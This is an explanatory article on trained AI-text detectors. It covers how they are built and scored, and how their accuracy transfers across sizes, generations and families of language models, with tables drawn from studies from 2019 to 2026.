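# AI-text detectors: transfer between language models, training data and comparable test results

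## How a trained detector works and how its accuracy is measured

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Universities want detectors to check student work, online platforms want them to catch spam and fake reviews, and AI developers want them to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models. Most detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples of known origin to sort texts into two classes, human and machine.

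*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports a detector that recognised output from the largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI published a general-purpose classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. According to *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), that classifier in some cases caught only 26% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 9% of human ones. The GPT-2 detector had an easier task because it was tested on text from the same model family as its training examples. In practice, a detector has to classify text from whatever model the writer chose, often one released after the detector was trained.

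### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A sampling procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

How the procedure picks matters a good deal. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed with GPT-2 that a search for the most probable continuation gives bland text that gets stuck in loops, whereas drawing tokens straight from the model's probabilities gives incoherent text. They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution: tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together come up too often. Three settings keep the tail in check, and a user can combine them:

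- Temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T below 1 favours likely tokens and a T above 1 unlikely ones.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales.

If four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 0.8.

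These sampling settings affect how soon a text becomes repetitive. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) ran one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same 2,000 prompts under 37 sampling settings and measured the average number of words before a text's vocabulary becomes repetitive. The average was about 95 words for human texts, compared with 28 for the model's texts at a temperature of 0.5 and 121 at a temperature of 1. At 1.2 it exceeded 7,000 because the output was nonsense.

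A detector can rely on such traces of the sampling procedure. Solaiman and colleagues trained one on text from the largest GPT-2 with top-k set to 40. It scored 99.1% on more text of that kind but 50.2% on the same model's text sampled at temperature 1, which is about chance because half the test texts were human. A detector trained on top-p samples scored at least 94% under all three procedures. The source model, meaning the language model that generated the machine texts, was the same throughout.

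Users of newer commercial models have less control over sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes a similar error message about temperature. These restrictions largely remove one source of variation in text from these models, though the company can still choose a different default for its next model.

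### From labelled texts to a score

To train a supervised detector, developers collect human texts and have a language model write a counterpart to each. David built the prompts from the title of a scientific article, the reference summary of a news story, or the prompt an amateur author had answered with a story. For *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had the model Mistral-7B answer 15,000 questions from a Reddit forum that already had human answers. This pairing keeps the subject matter the same in the human and machine texts, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by topic.

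Researchers have to remove other shortcuts by hand. Machine answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a classifier can do well by measuring length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, deleted openings such as "Certainly!", along with section titles, bullet points and asterisks. Real machine text often keeps these features, so in this respect a cleaned test is harder than detection in practice.

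Training usually starts with an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole passage and turns it into a list of numbers. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are two widely used encoders, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The detector's makers add a small layer with two outputs, one for "human" and one for "machine", and run the labelled texts through the network, adjusting its weights after each batch to reduce the errors. This step, called fine-tuning, is short. Baidya and colleagues made one pass through the training texts for most of the encoders in their study, and Xia and colleagues made three. The makers also keep some labelled texts out of training to test the detector. Baidya and colleagues held back 20%.

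For each new text the two outputs give a score. David subtracts the human output from the machine output:

S = z(machine) − z(human)

Baidya and colleagues convert the outputs into a number between 0 and 1, which for two classes equals 1 / (1 + e^(−S)). This number and S rank any set of texts in the same order. The number looks like the probability that a machine wrote the text, but it reflects a training set in which half of the texts were machine-written, and few real sets of essays have that proportion. Accuracy also depends on text length. The 2019 GPT-2 detector needed roughly 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy.

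A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into a verdict. Many studies set the threshold at 0.5. David instead runs a large collection of human texts through the finished detector and sets the threshold at the score that only a chosen share of them exceeds, for instance 1 in 100. This method requires no machine-written texts, but a very small share requires a great many human texts.

A zero-shot detector scores how predictable a text is to one or more existing language models, without being trained on labelled examples. Binoculars, for example, compares the predictions of two related models. A zero-shot detector still needs a threshold, which someone has to set using texts of known origin.

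Watermark checks are a separate technology that looks for a mark deliberately added to the text by the source model's developer. Anthropic has committed to adding such marks for Claude models launched in the EU since August 2026.

### What can change between training and use

Besides sampling settings, the text a detector is used on can differ from its training text in the source model, the domain (the kind of writing, such as news or product reviews) and the prompt. In ordinary use, all of these can differ at once. For example, a detector trained on one model's news stories may have to classify an essay that another model wrote from a student's elaborate instructions. If it gets the essay wrong, nobody can tell which difference caused the error.

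Xia and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of prompt, language model and domain. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains and had seven models write counterparts under six kinds of prompt, which produced 504,000 machine texts. The prompts ranged from a bare title and length to a multi-stage procedure in which the model criticised and rewrote its own draft. They trained a separate detector for each of the 168 combinations, then tested it on texts that differed from its training data in only the prompt, the model or the domain. Accuracy was nearly perfect when test and training conditions matched and fell substantially when they did not.

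*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Xia's, which tests how well a narrowly trained detector works on other text. The paper trains classifiers on a broad mixture that leaves out one model family, one domain, or one of each. This is closer to the situation of a commercial detector, which has been trained on text from many models and then has to classify text from a new one.

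The prompt used to generate a text is easy to overlook because the finished text isn't labelled with it. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025), the report of a competition between detectors, found noticeably lower accuracy on texts generated with prompts that the organisers had reworded to make the output more like human writing.

If the detector's threshold is fixed, a new source model or prompt may cause it to miss more machine text, but it won't raise more false alarms because the human texts stay the same. A new domain changes the human texts too, so both kinds of error can increase.

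### Accuracy, true positives and false positives

Any test of a detector sorts the texts into four groups. True positives (TP) are machine texts that the detector flags and false negatives (FN) are machine texts that it misses. False positives (FP) are human texts that it flags and true negatives (TN) are human texts that it lets pass. The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of machine texts that the detector flags.
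- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of human texts that it wrongly flags.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all texts that it classifies correctly.

If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% checks 10,000 essays, of which language models wrote 1,000, it flags 900 of the machine essays and 90 of the 9,000 human essays. About 9% of its 990 flags are therefore wrong, while its accuracy is (900 + 8,910) / 10,000, or 98.1%. With an FPR of 0.1% and the same TPR, it flags 9 human essays, about 1% of its 909 flags, but its accuracy rises only to 98.9%.

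The share of wrong flags also depends on how common machine writing is. If π stands for the fraction of texts that are machine-written, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − π) × FPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If only 100 of the 10,000 essays are machine-written, the detector with an FPR of 1% flags 90 machine-written essays and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The table lists these cases with the two rates that David gives for OpenAI's withdrawn classifier.

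| Machine essays among 10,000 | TPR | FPR | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9.1% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52.4% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 (OpenAI's 2023 classifier) | 26% | 9% | 260 | 810 | 75.7% | 84.5% |

Accuracy is a poor guide in all these cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 essays are machine-written, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the OpenAI classifier. If only 100 are machine-written, the program is 99% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the detector in the third row.

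### TPR at a fixed FPR, and AUROC

Because false accusations are harmful, many researchers first fix the FPR at a tolerated rate α, such as 1%, by choosing the threshold τ so that a share α of human texts score above it. They then measure the TPR at that FPR, which is the share of machine texts that score above τ. Raising τ lowers both rates, so the result in the second row of the table, the same 90% TPR with a tenth of the false positives, would normally require a better detector, not just a higher threshold.

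AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold at all. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(S(machine text) > S(human text))

for one machine text and one human text picked at random, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Dubois and colleagues saw AUROC fall from 0.99 to 0.01 in some cases when they changed nothing but the sampling settings, so that a human text outscored a machine text in about 99 pairs out of 100.

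A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low FPR. Suppose 3% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 97% score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.97. But to keep the FPR at 1%, the threshold must lie within the top 3% of human texts, above every machine text, so the TPR is zero. David's measurements come close to this. On news stories by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Binoculars reached an AUROC of 97% but a TPR of only 1% at an FPR of 1%. A RoBERTa detector that David had trained on GPT-4o's output reached 100% on both measures.

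A detector can also keep ranking texts well under new conditions while its threshold stops working. Baidya and colleagues trained a DeBERTa detector on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested it on the Reddit answers, half by people and half by Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.876, but the accuracy was only 57.3%. The average score was 0.85 for the human answers and above 0.999 for the machine ones, so almost all the answers scored above the midpoint. If the detector flagged practically all the machine answers, as those averages suggest, an accuracy of 57.3% on a balanced test implies that it also flagged about 85% of the human answers. A threshold much closer to 1 would have prevented some of these errors.

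TPR at a fixed FPR can hide the same fault, depending on how researchers set the threshold. If they reset it using human texts from the new domain, the TPR describes a detector already adjusted to that domain. If they keep the threshold from the old domain, the actual FPR may be far from the stated 1%.

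## Transfer between sizes and generations of one model family

Transfer is a detector's performance on text from a model whose output was not in its training data. The mildest case is transfer within one model family, from a smaller version to a larger one or from one release to the next, because the same developer built both models in much the same way. Researchers usually present such tests as a transfer matrix, a table with the training model on one axis and the tested model on the other. The diagonal cells show how a detector performs on text from the model it was trained on, and the other cells show transfer.

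### Four sizes of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Solaiman and colleagues sampled text from each size in three ways: at temperature 1 with no other restriction, with top-k set to 40, and with top-p set at random between 0.8 and 1. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on each of the 12 resulting kinds of machine text and tested each detector on all 12. Each test used 5,000 human texts from the web and 5,000 machine texts, cut to 510 tokens.

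The matrix has 144 cells. The table gives the accuracy of four of the detectors on text sampled the same way as their training text.

| Detector trained on | Tested on 124M | Tested on 355M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, temperature 1 | 99.2% | 97.3% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| 774M, temperature 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| 774M, top-p | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
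| 1.5B, top-p | 96.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

Detectors trained on a larger model's text transferred to smaller models better than the reverse. At temperature 1, the detector trained on the 774M model was 99.2% accurate on the smallest model's text, while the detector trained on the smallest model was 92.0% accurate on the 774M model's text and 85.0% accurate on the largest model's. When half the test set is human-written, accuracy equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so if the FPR was 1%, an accuracy of 85.0% means the detector caught about 71% of the machine texts.

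Model size mattered much less than sampling method. Top-k detectors failed on temperature-1 text, and those trained on the two largest models scored between 50.0% and 50.8% whichever size of model had generated the text.

Solaiman and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. At temperature 1, its accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model to 74% on the largest. They concluded that text from larger models would become harder to detect. This has largely not happened for detectors tested on the same model they were trained on. David's detectors catch 98% of GPT-4o text and 98% of o4-mini text at an FPR of 1%, though both are much later OpenAI models. Detectors have more difficulty with text from models they were not trained on.

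### From a medium-sized model to its larger version

Four years later, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They found that a detector trained on text from a medium-sized model works well on text from the larger version, and that transfer in the other direction is slightly worse. The detectors are supervised, and "zero-shot" in the title means that they were trained without examples from the tested model.

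They collected 5,000 human texts in each of three domains: news, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They gave the first 20 tokens of each text to 13 language models, which continued it under top-p sampling with p = 0.96, and they cut the results to about 120 tokens. For each model they then fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, an encoder comparable to RoBERTa, on 80% of the texts. They measured transfer from a model M to a model N by the accuracy gap:

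Gap (M to N) = accuracy on N's text of the detector trained on N − accuracy on N's text of the detector trained on M

A gap of zero means that training on M served as well as training on N. A negative gap means that it served better.

| Smaller and larger model | News, smaller to larger | News, larger to smaller | Reviews, smaller to larger | Reviews, larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.46 | 1.47 | 5.48 |
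| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.11 | 1.18 | −1.50 | 1.47 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.04 | 2.16 | −2.31 | 3.41 |
| GPT-2 774M and 1.5B | −4.40 | 4.94 | −0.02 | 0.32 |

The gaps are in percentage points. In all eight comparisons, the gap is smaller when the detector is trained on the smaller model and tested on the larger one than the other way round. Pu and colleagues conjecture that a medium-sized model leaves traces in its text that are similar to those of its larger version but more varied, so training on it exposes a detector to most of what the larger model produces.

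The negative gap for GPT-2 on news arose because one detector was better on both models' text. The detector trained on the 774M version beat the one trained on the 1.5B version by 4.40 percentage points on the larger model's text and 4.94 on the smaller model's text. The same holds for LLaMA in both domains. This fits the conjecture that the smaller model's text is better training material, but a training run that went badly could also explain it. Each test set held about 1,000 texts, so one percentage point is about ten texts.

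The conflict with the 2019 matrix is smaller than it looks, partly because Solaiman and colleagues compared raw accuracies, which depend in part on how hard the tested model's text is for any detector. Pu and colleagues compared accuracy gaps, which subtract that difficulty. Both teams tested the 774M and 1.5B GPT-2 models. In the 2019 matrix with top-p sampling, the 1.5B detector scored 96.6% on 774M text and the 774M detector scored 95.7% on 1.5B text, so transfer from larger to smaller looks better. The accuracy gaps for the same cells are 1.3 points from larger to smaller and 0.3 points from smaller to larger, so by this measure transfer from smaller to larger is better, as Pu and colleagues found.

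The other reason is the difference in size between the models. In the three pairs whose sizes are public, the larger model has about twice as many parameters as the smaller. The worst result in the table of GPT-2 detectors came from training on the model with 124 million parameters and testing on the one with 1.5 billion, which is about twelve times larger. Together, the two studies suggest that a detector loses little performance when the target model is half or twice the size of the one it was trained on, but a good deal when the target is far larger.

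GPT-3 and GPT-4 do not fully fit this account because, as Pu and colleagues note, GPT-3 is not strictly a small version of GPT-4. The pair is closer to a change of generation, and it has the largest average gaps of the four pairs.

### Successive generations from OpenAI and Anthropic

David tested transfer between generations directly, using four models each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (both April 2025). Two of the Anthropic models came out in 2024, Claude 3 Opus in March and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The other two came out in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 Sonnet in May. He fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa-base detector on each model's text and tested it on text from all four models of the same developer. The tables give the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over ten training runs with different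 random seeds. Each row is a detector, and each column is a model whose text it was tested on.

| Detector trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

| Detector trained on | Tested on Claude 3 Opus | Tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tested on Claude 4 Sonnet |
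|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

The detector trained on GPT-3.5 catches 97% of that model's text, 92% of GPT-4o's, 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. David interprets this as a loss that grows with the distance between generations, and the OpenAI table broadly supports this. Calendar time is a poor measure of that distance. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month, yet the GPT-3.5 detector catches more than twice as much text from GPT-4.1. Transfer between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months apart, is 69% in one direction and 58% in the other. Transfer between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, released eleven months apart, is 85% and 87%. The three Sonnet models form a group in which each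 model's detector catches at least 79% of the text from each of the others. Claude 3 Opus, which belongs to a larger and more expensive line, falls outside this group.

David also finds that transfer is asymmetric, with newer detectors doing better on older models than older detectors do on newer ones. For OpenAI, the average TPR is 77% from newer to older and 63% from older to newer. Almost all of that difference comes from o4-mini. The o4-mini detector catches 56% of GPT-3.5's text and 96% of GPT-4.1's, while the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 detectors catch 22% and 75% of o4-mini's. Without o4-mini, the averages are 78% and 77%. In the Anthropic table, the asymmetry runs slightly the other way, with 68% from newer to older and 72% from older to newer. It is safer to conclude that o4-mini is an unusually good model to train on, at least for detecting its predecessors, than that newer models are in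 general.

o4-mini's text may make good training material because the habits that distinguish it are subtle. A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples most easily. If GPT-3.5's text has conspicuous habits, a detector trained on it can rely on these and ignore subtler ones, and it then fails on a model that has lost the conspicuous ones. A detector trained on o4-mini has to use the subtler habits, some of which older models share. The detector trained on the harder text would therefore transfer better, as with the larger sizes of GPT-2. The tables are compatible with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they give detection rates and not the features the detectors used. The amount of training data does not explain the asymmetry, because the o4-mini detector had about 800 labelled examples per domain and the GPT-3.5 detector about 4,000.

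Several limits apply to these figures:

- The texts are short. David cut them to at most 256 tokens, roughly 180 words, and detectors do better on longer passages.
- The OpenAI tests cover scientific articles, news and amateur fiction, all in English. The Anthropic tests leave out news.
- The training sets are small and uneven. GPT-4.1 had 667 labelled examples per domain and each Claude model 800, half of them human.
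- The threshold rests on few texts. Each Claude data set contains 800 human texts before David divides it into training, development and test parts, so the 1% that fixes the threshold comes to fewer than eight texts.
- The newest model is Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025.

Results for detectors tested on the same model they were trained on also vary within the thesis. In the transfer table, the detector trained on Claude 3 Opus catches 85% of that model's text, but when David reports the two domains separately, the supervised detector catches 100% of its academic text and 99% of its fiction. Differences of a few points between cells should therefore be given little weight, but this variation is far too small to explain the fall from 97% to 22%.

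### Generations after May 2025

In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 write essays on two public prompts from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. His detectors use the perplexity of the text, a measure of how surprising it is to a language model, rather than the text itself. Hao computed perplexity with GPT-2 for whole essays and for single sentences. A detector trained on any of the first five models reaches an AUROC above 0.8 on the other four, and often above 0.9. Detectors trained on o4-mini and GPT-5 work on each other's text but perform poorly on the first five models, and detectors trained on those five perform poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5.

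Like David, Hao finds a break between o4-mini and the earlier models. A training emphasis on reasoning cannot by itself explain the break, because o1 and o3-mini are also OpenAI reasoning models and fall on the older side of it. Each test used only 100 human and 100 machine essays, and a detector with an AUROC above 0.8 can still have a low TPR at an FPR of 1%.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. The models date from June 2023 to August 2026. Each one condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded these into a new abstract, at temperature 1. Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned RoBERTa-base detectors on the pairs of original and rewritten abstracts, and set each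 detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on 5,000 other human abstracts. They averaged every result over ten random splits of the data.

Detectors trained on the tested model itself caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. To simulate the day of a new release, Nakajima and Mizuno then trained a detector on all of a developer's earlier models in the study and tested it on the next one. The detector caught at least 85.5% of the new model's rewrites for 18 of 20 releases. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

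| New model | Training models | Share of the new model's rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | 94.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 | 99.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% |

Muse-Glimmer belongs to Meta's Muse line, which followed Llama, so one could call it the start of a new family at the same company. GPT-5 kept the GPT name and came out less than four months after GPT-4.1. By contrast, a detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which appeared nearly two years later. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tested detectors on successive versions of a family, but they trained their supervised detectors only on the earliest version. Nakajima and Mizuno retrained at every release, which let them show that the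 losses come at a few abrupt transitions instead of building up with each version. Those transitions also had the largest changes in vocabulary.

The failures at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were not limited to one type of detector or one prompt. A detector that used only word frequencies caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. With two other prompts and a smaller training set, RoBERTa detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models caught 5.8% and 7.9% of GPT-5's rewrites. Detectors trained on GPT-5 itself caught more than 93%. Raising the tolerated FPR to 5% increased the detection rates of the main experiment's RoBERTa detectors to 57.9% for GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer's.

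These results also weaken the idea that detectors trained on newer models can detect text from older ones. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models from the same developer in both directions. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the earlier model caught fewer than half of the later one's rewrites, and in 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later model caught fewer than half of the earlier one's. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, and detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models, from June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's. David's o4-mini detector still caught 56% of GPT-3.5's text, but the gap between those two models is much smaller. The two studies' percentages are not strictly comparable, because Nakajima and Mizuno had models rewrite human abstracts while David had models write new texts from short prompts. Nakajima and Mizuno's corpus also comes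 from a single journal and includes no text from Claude models.

Commercial detectors train on text from many models, so their results on a new release do not measure transfer from one particular predecessor, but they do show how much a new generation can matter. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports experiments run after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The commercial detector Pangram flagged only 34% of the new model's output as written or assisted by AI, although it was nearly perfect on older models. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on rewrites by 23 models in September 2026, it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. They found no significant link between a model's release date and the share of its rewrites that Pangram missed.

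*LLMTrace* (2025), which introduces a collection of texts for training and testing detectors, likewise offers no evidence that newer models are inherently harder to detect. One of its detectors scored higher on text from newer models, probably because its training data matched newer commercial models such as GPT-4o well but included few examples from the small open models that were the older ones in the test.

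GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than any model in the Nakajima and Mizuno study. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written mathematical text, includes a small test of both, using 100 proofs and 100 prose passages per model. Three detectors that the team had trained on earlier models caught between 20% and 47% of GPT-6 Astra's passages, depending on the detector and the kind of passage, and flagged no human passages. Pangram 4, a later version of the commercial detector, labelled between 8% and 23% of GPT-6 Astra's passages as AI-written or mixed.

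## Transfer between families from different developers

A detector trained on one company's models will regularly be used on text from another's, because writers can choose among many companies' products. Results vary more between studies of this kind of transfer than between studies of successive models from a single developer. In some studies a detector loses only a few percentage points on a competitor's model, while in others it gets a large share of the texts wrong. Much of the variation comes from what else changed between training and testing, and from how the researchers turned scores into results.

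### The first tests, in 2023

For the master's thesis *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution*, Sarvazyan (2023) trained detectors on text from one of two model families and tested them on both. One family consisted of three openly available BLOOM models with 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. The other consisted of three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 line: babbage, curie and text-davinci-003, with about 1, 7 and 175 billion parameters. The texts, in English and Spanish, came from the same five domains for both families, so only the source models changed. Each detector was trained on about 11,000 machine texts and as many human ones. There were three kinds of detector: a monolingual encoder (DeBERTa for English, MarIA for Spanish), the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, and BLOOM-560M, a small BLOOM model turned into a classifier.

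Sarvazyan reports F1, which is computed separately for the two classes:

F1(machine) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(human) = 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Here it runs from 0 to 100, and guessing on a balanced test gives about 50.

| Training family | Detector | English, BLOOM text | English, GPT text | Spanish, BLOOM text | Spanish, GPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | DeBERTa or MarIA | 95.0 | 78.4 | 96.3 | 67.4 |
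| BLOOM | XLM-RoBERTa | 92.6 | 80.1 | 91.0 | 75.1 |
| BLOOM | BLOOM-560M | 93.8 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 69.3 |
| GPT | DeBERTa or MarIA | 85.3 | 88.9 | 66.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT | XLM-RoBERTa | 82.2 | 88.4 | 73.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT | BLOOM-560M | 76.0 | 89.7 | 63.3 | 90.9 |

Every detector did worse on the family it had not seen, by 4 to 29 points. *Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023), a conference presentation of the same work, describes transfer from BLOOM to GPT as especially bad. That is true in English, but in Spanish transfer from GPT to BLOOM was worse, by 1 to 6 points.

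Even in English, the direction of transfer matters less than it seems, because GPT text was harder to learn. Detectors trained on GPT text scored 88 to 90 on their own family, against 93 to 95 for those trained on BLOOM text. The accuracy gap that Pu and colleagues used allows for this by comparing detectors on the same test text, and it works just as well with macro-F1. On GPT text, the DeBERTa detector trained on BLOOM scored 10.5 points below the one trained on GPT. On BLOOM text, the GPT-trained detector scored 9.7 points below the BLOOM-trained one. For XLM-RoBERTa, the gaps were 8.3 points on GPT text and 10.4 points on BLOOM text. Only the BLOOM-560M detector had a clearly larger gap when transferring from BLOOM to GPT than in the other direction.

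Macro-F1 also hides which kind of error increased. When half the test texts are human, the two F1 scores fix both error rates:

F1(machine) = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

F1(human) = 2 × (1 − FPR) / (3 − TPR − FPR)

Solving these for the English DeBERTa detector trained on BLOOM gives a TPR of about 99% on BLOOM text and 68% on GPT text. The FPR is about 9% in the BLOOM test and 11% in the GPT test. The detector missed far more machine text from the new family but raised hardly any more false alarms, as expected when the domains stay the same. The GPT-trained DeBERTa detector had an FPR of about 21% on its own family's test, and such rates are too high for university use.

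Transfer between sizes looked much better. Sarvazyan regrouped the same texts by the approximate number of parameters and obtained these macro-F1 scores with DeBERTa in English:

| Training group | Tested on 1 billion | Tested on 7 billion | Tested on 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (BLOOM-1.7B and babbage) | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| 7 billion (BLOOM-7.1B and curie) | 87.4 | 85.2 | 92.2 |
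| 175 billion (text-davinci-003) | 72.6 | 81.6 | 92.1 |

The two smaller groups each contain a BLOOM model and a GPT model, so a detector trained on either group was trained on text from both families. The largest group contains only text-davinci-003, and the detector trained on it was the one that failed on the smallest models. That detector also had half as much training text. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure is due to model size.

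text-davinci-003 differs from the other five models in another way: OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, whereas the others were base models, which simply continue a text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023), in *From Text to Source*, tested this difference on a much larger set of models. They took about 50 openly available models from families such as GPT-2, LLaMA, OPT and Pythia, with up to 70 billion parameters, and gave each the first ten words of web documents to continue. For each model they fine-tuned DeBERTa on 800 machine texts and 800 human ones, then measured its AUROC on every other model's text, averaged over five training runs.

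Detectors trained on text from chat models, which are further trained to hold conversations, recognised text from other chat models but had limited success with base models. Detectors trained on base models did well on both. In the table above, for example, training on the small base models transferred to text-davinci-003, but training on text-davinci-003 transferred poorly to the small models. The exception was the chat version of LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, as the detector trained on its text scored highest of all. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to how faithfully the model followed the instruction to continue the text.

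They also found that larger models were harder to detect, particularly for detectors trained on small ones. Training a detector on a very large model improved detection of other large models but worsened detection of small ones. Sarvazyan's largest group behaved the same way.

The two teams disagree about how much the family matters. Antoun and colleagues found no consistent pattern between families, except that GPT-2 and LLaMA text was somewhat harder to detect than text from other models of similar size. Some detectors transferred unusually well or badly for no apparent reason. Antoun and colleagues suggest that most of these families were trained on overlapping collections of web text and so wrote alike. Consistent with this, a classifier trained in a separate experiment to tell eleven families and human writing apart reached an F1 of only 37%.

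BLOOM and GPT-3 were easier to tell apart. In a competition that Sarvazyan helped to organise, teams built systems to identify which of the same six models had written each text. In the median results for English, the systems attributed about 94% of the texts by the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model to a BLOOM model, though often one of the wrong size. Two families whose writing differs this much make a harder transfer test than two families trained on much the same text.

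Antoun and colleagues warn against treating their scores as predictions of real-world performance. They used a single sampling setup, included no models that are available only through a company's interface, and filtered out short, repetitive or apologetic outputs before training.

### Tests in which only the source model changes

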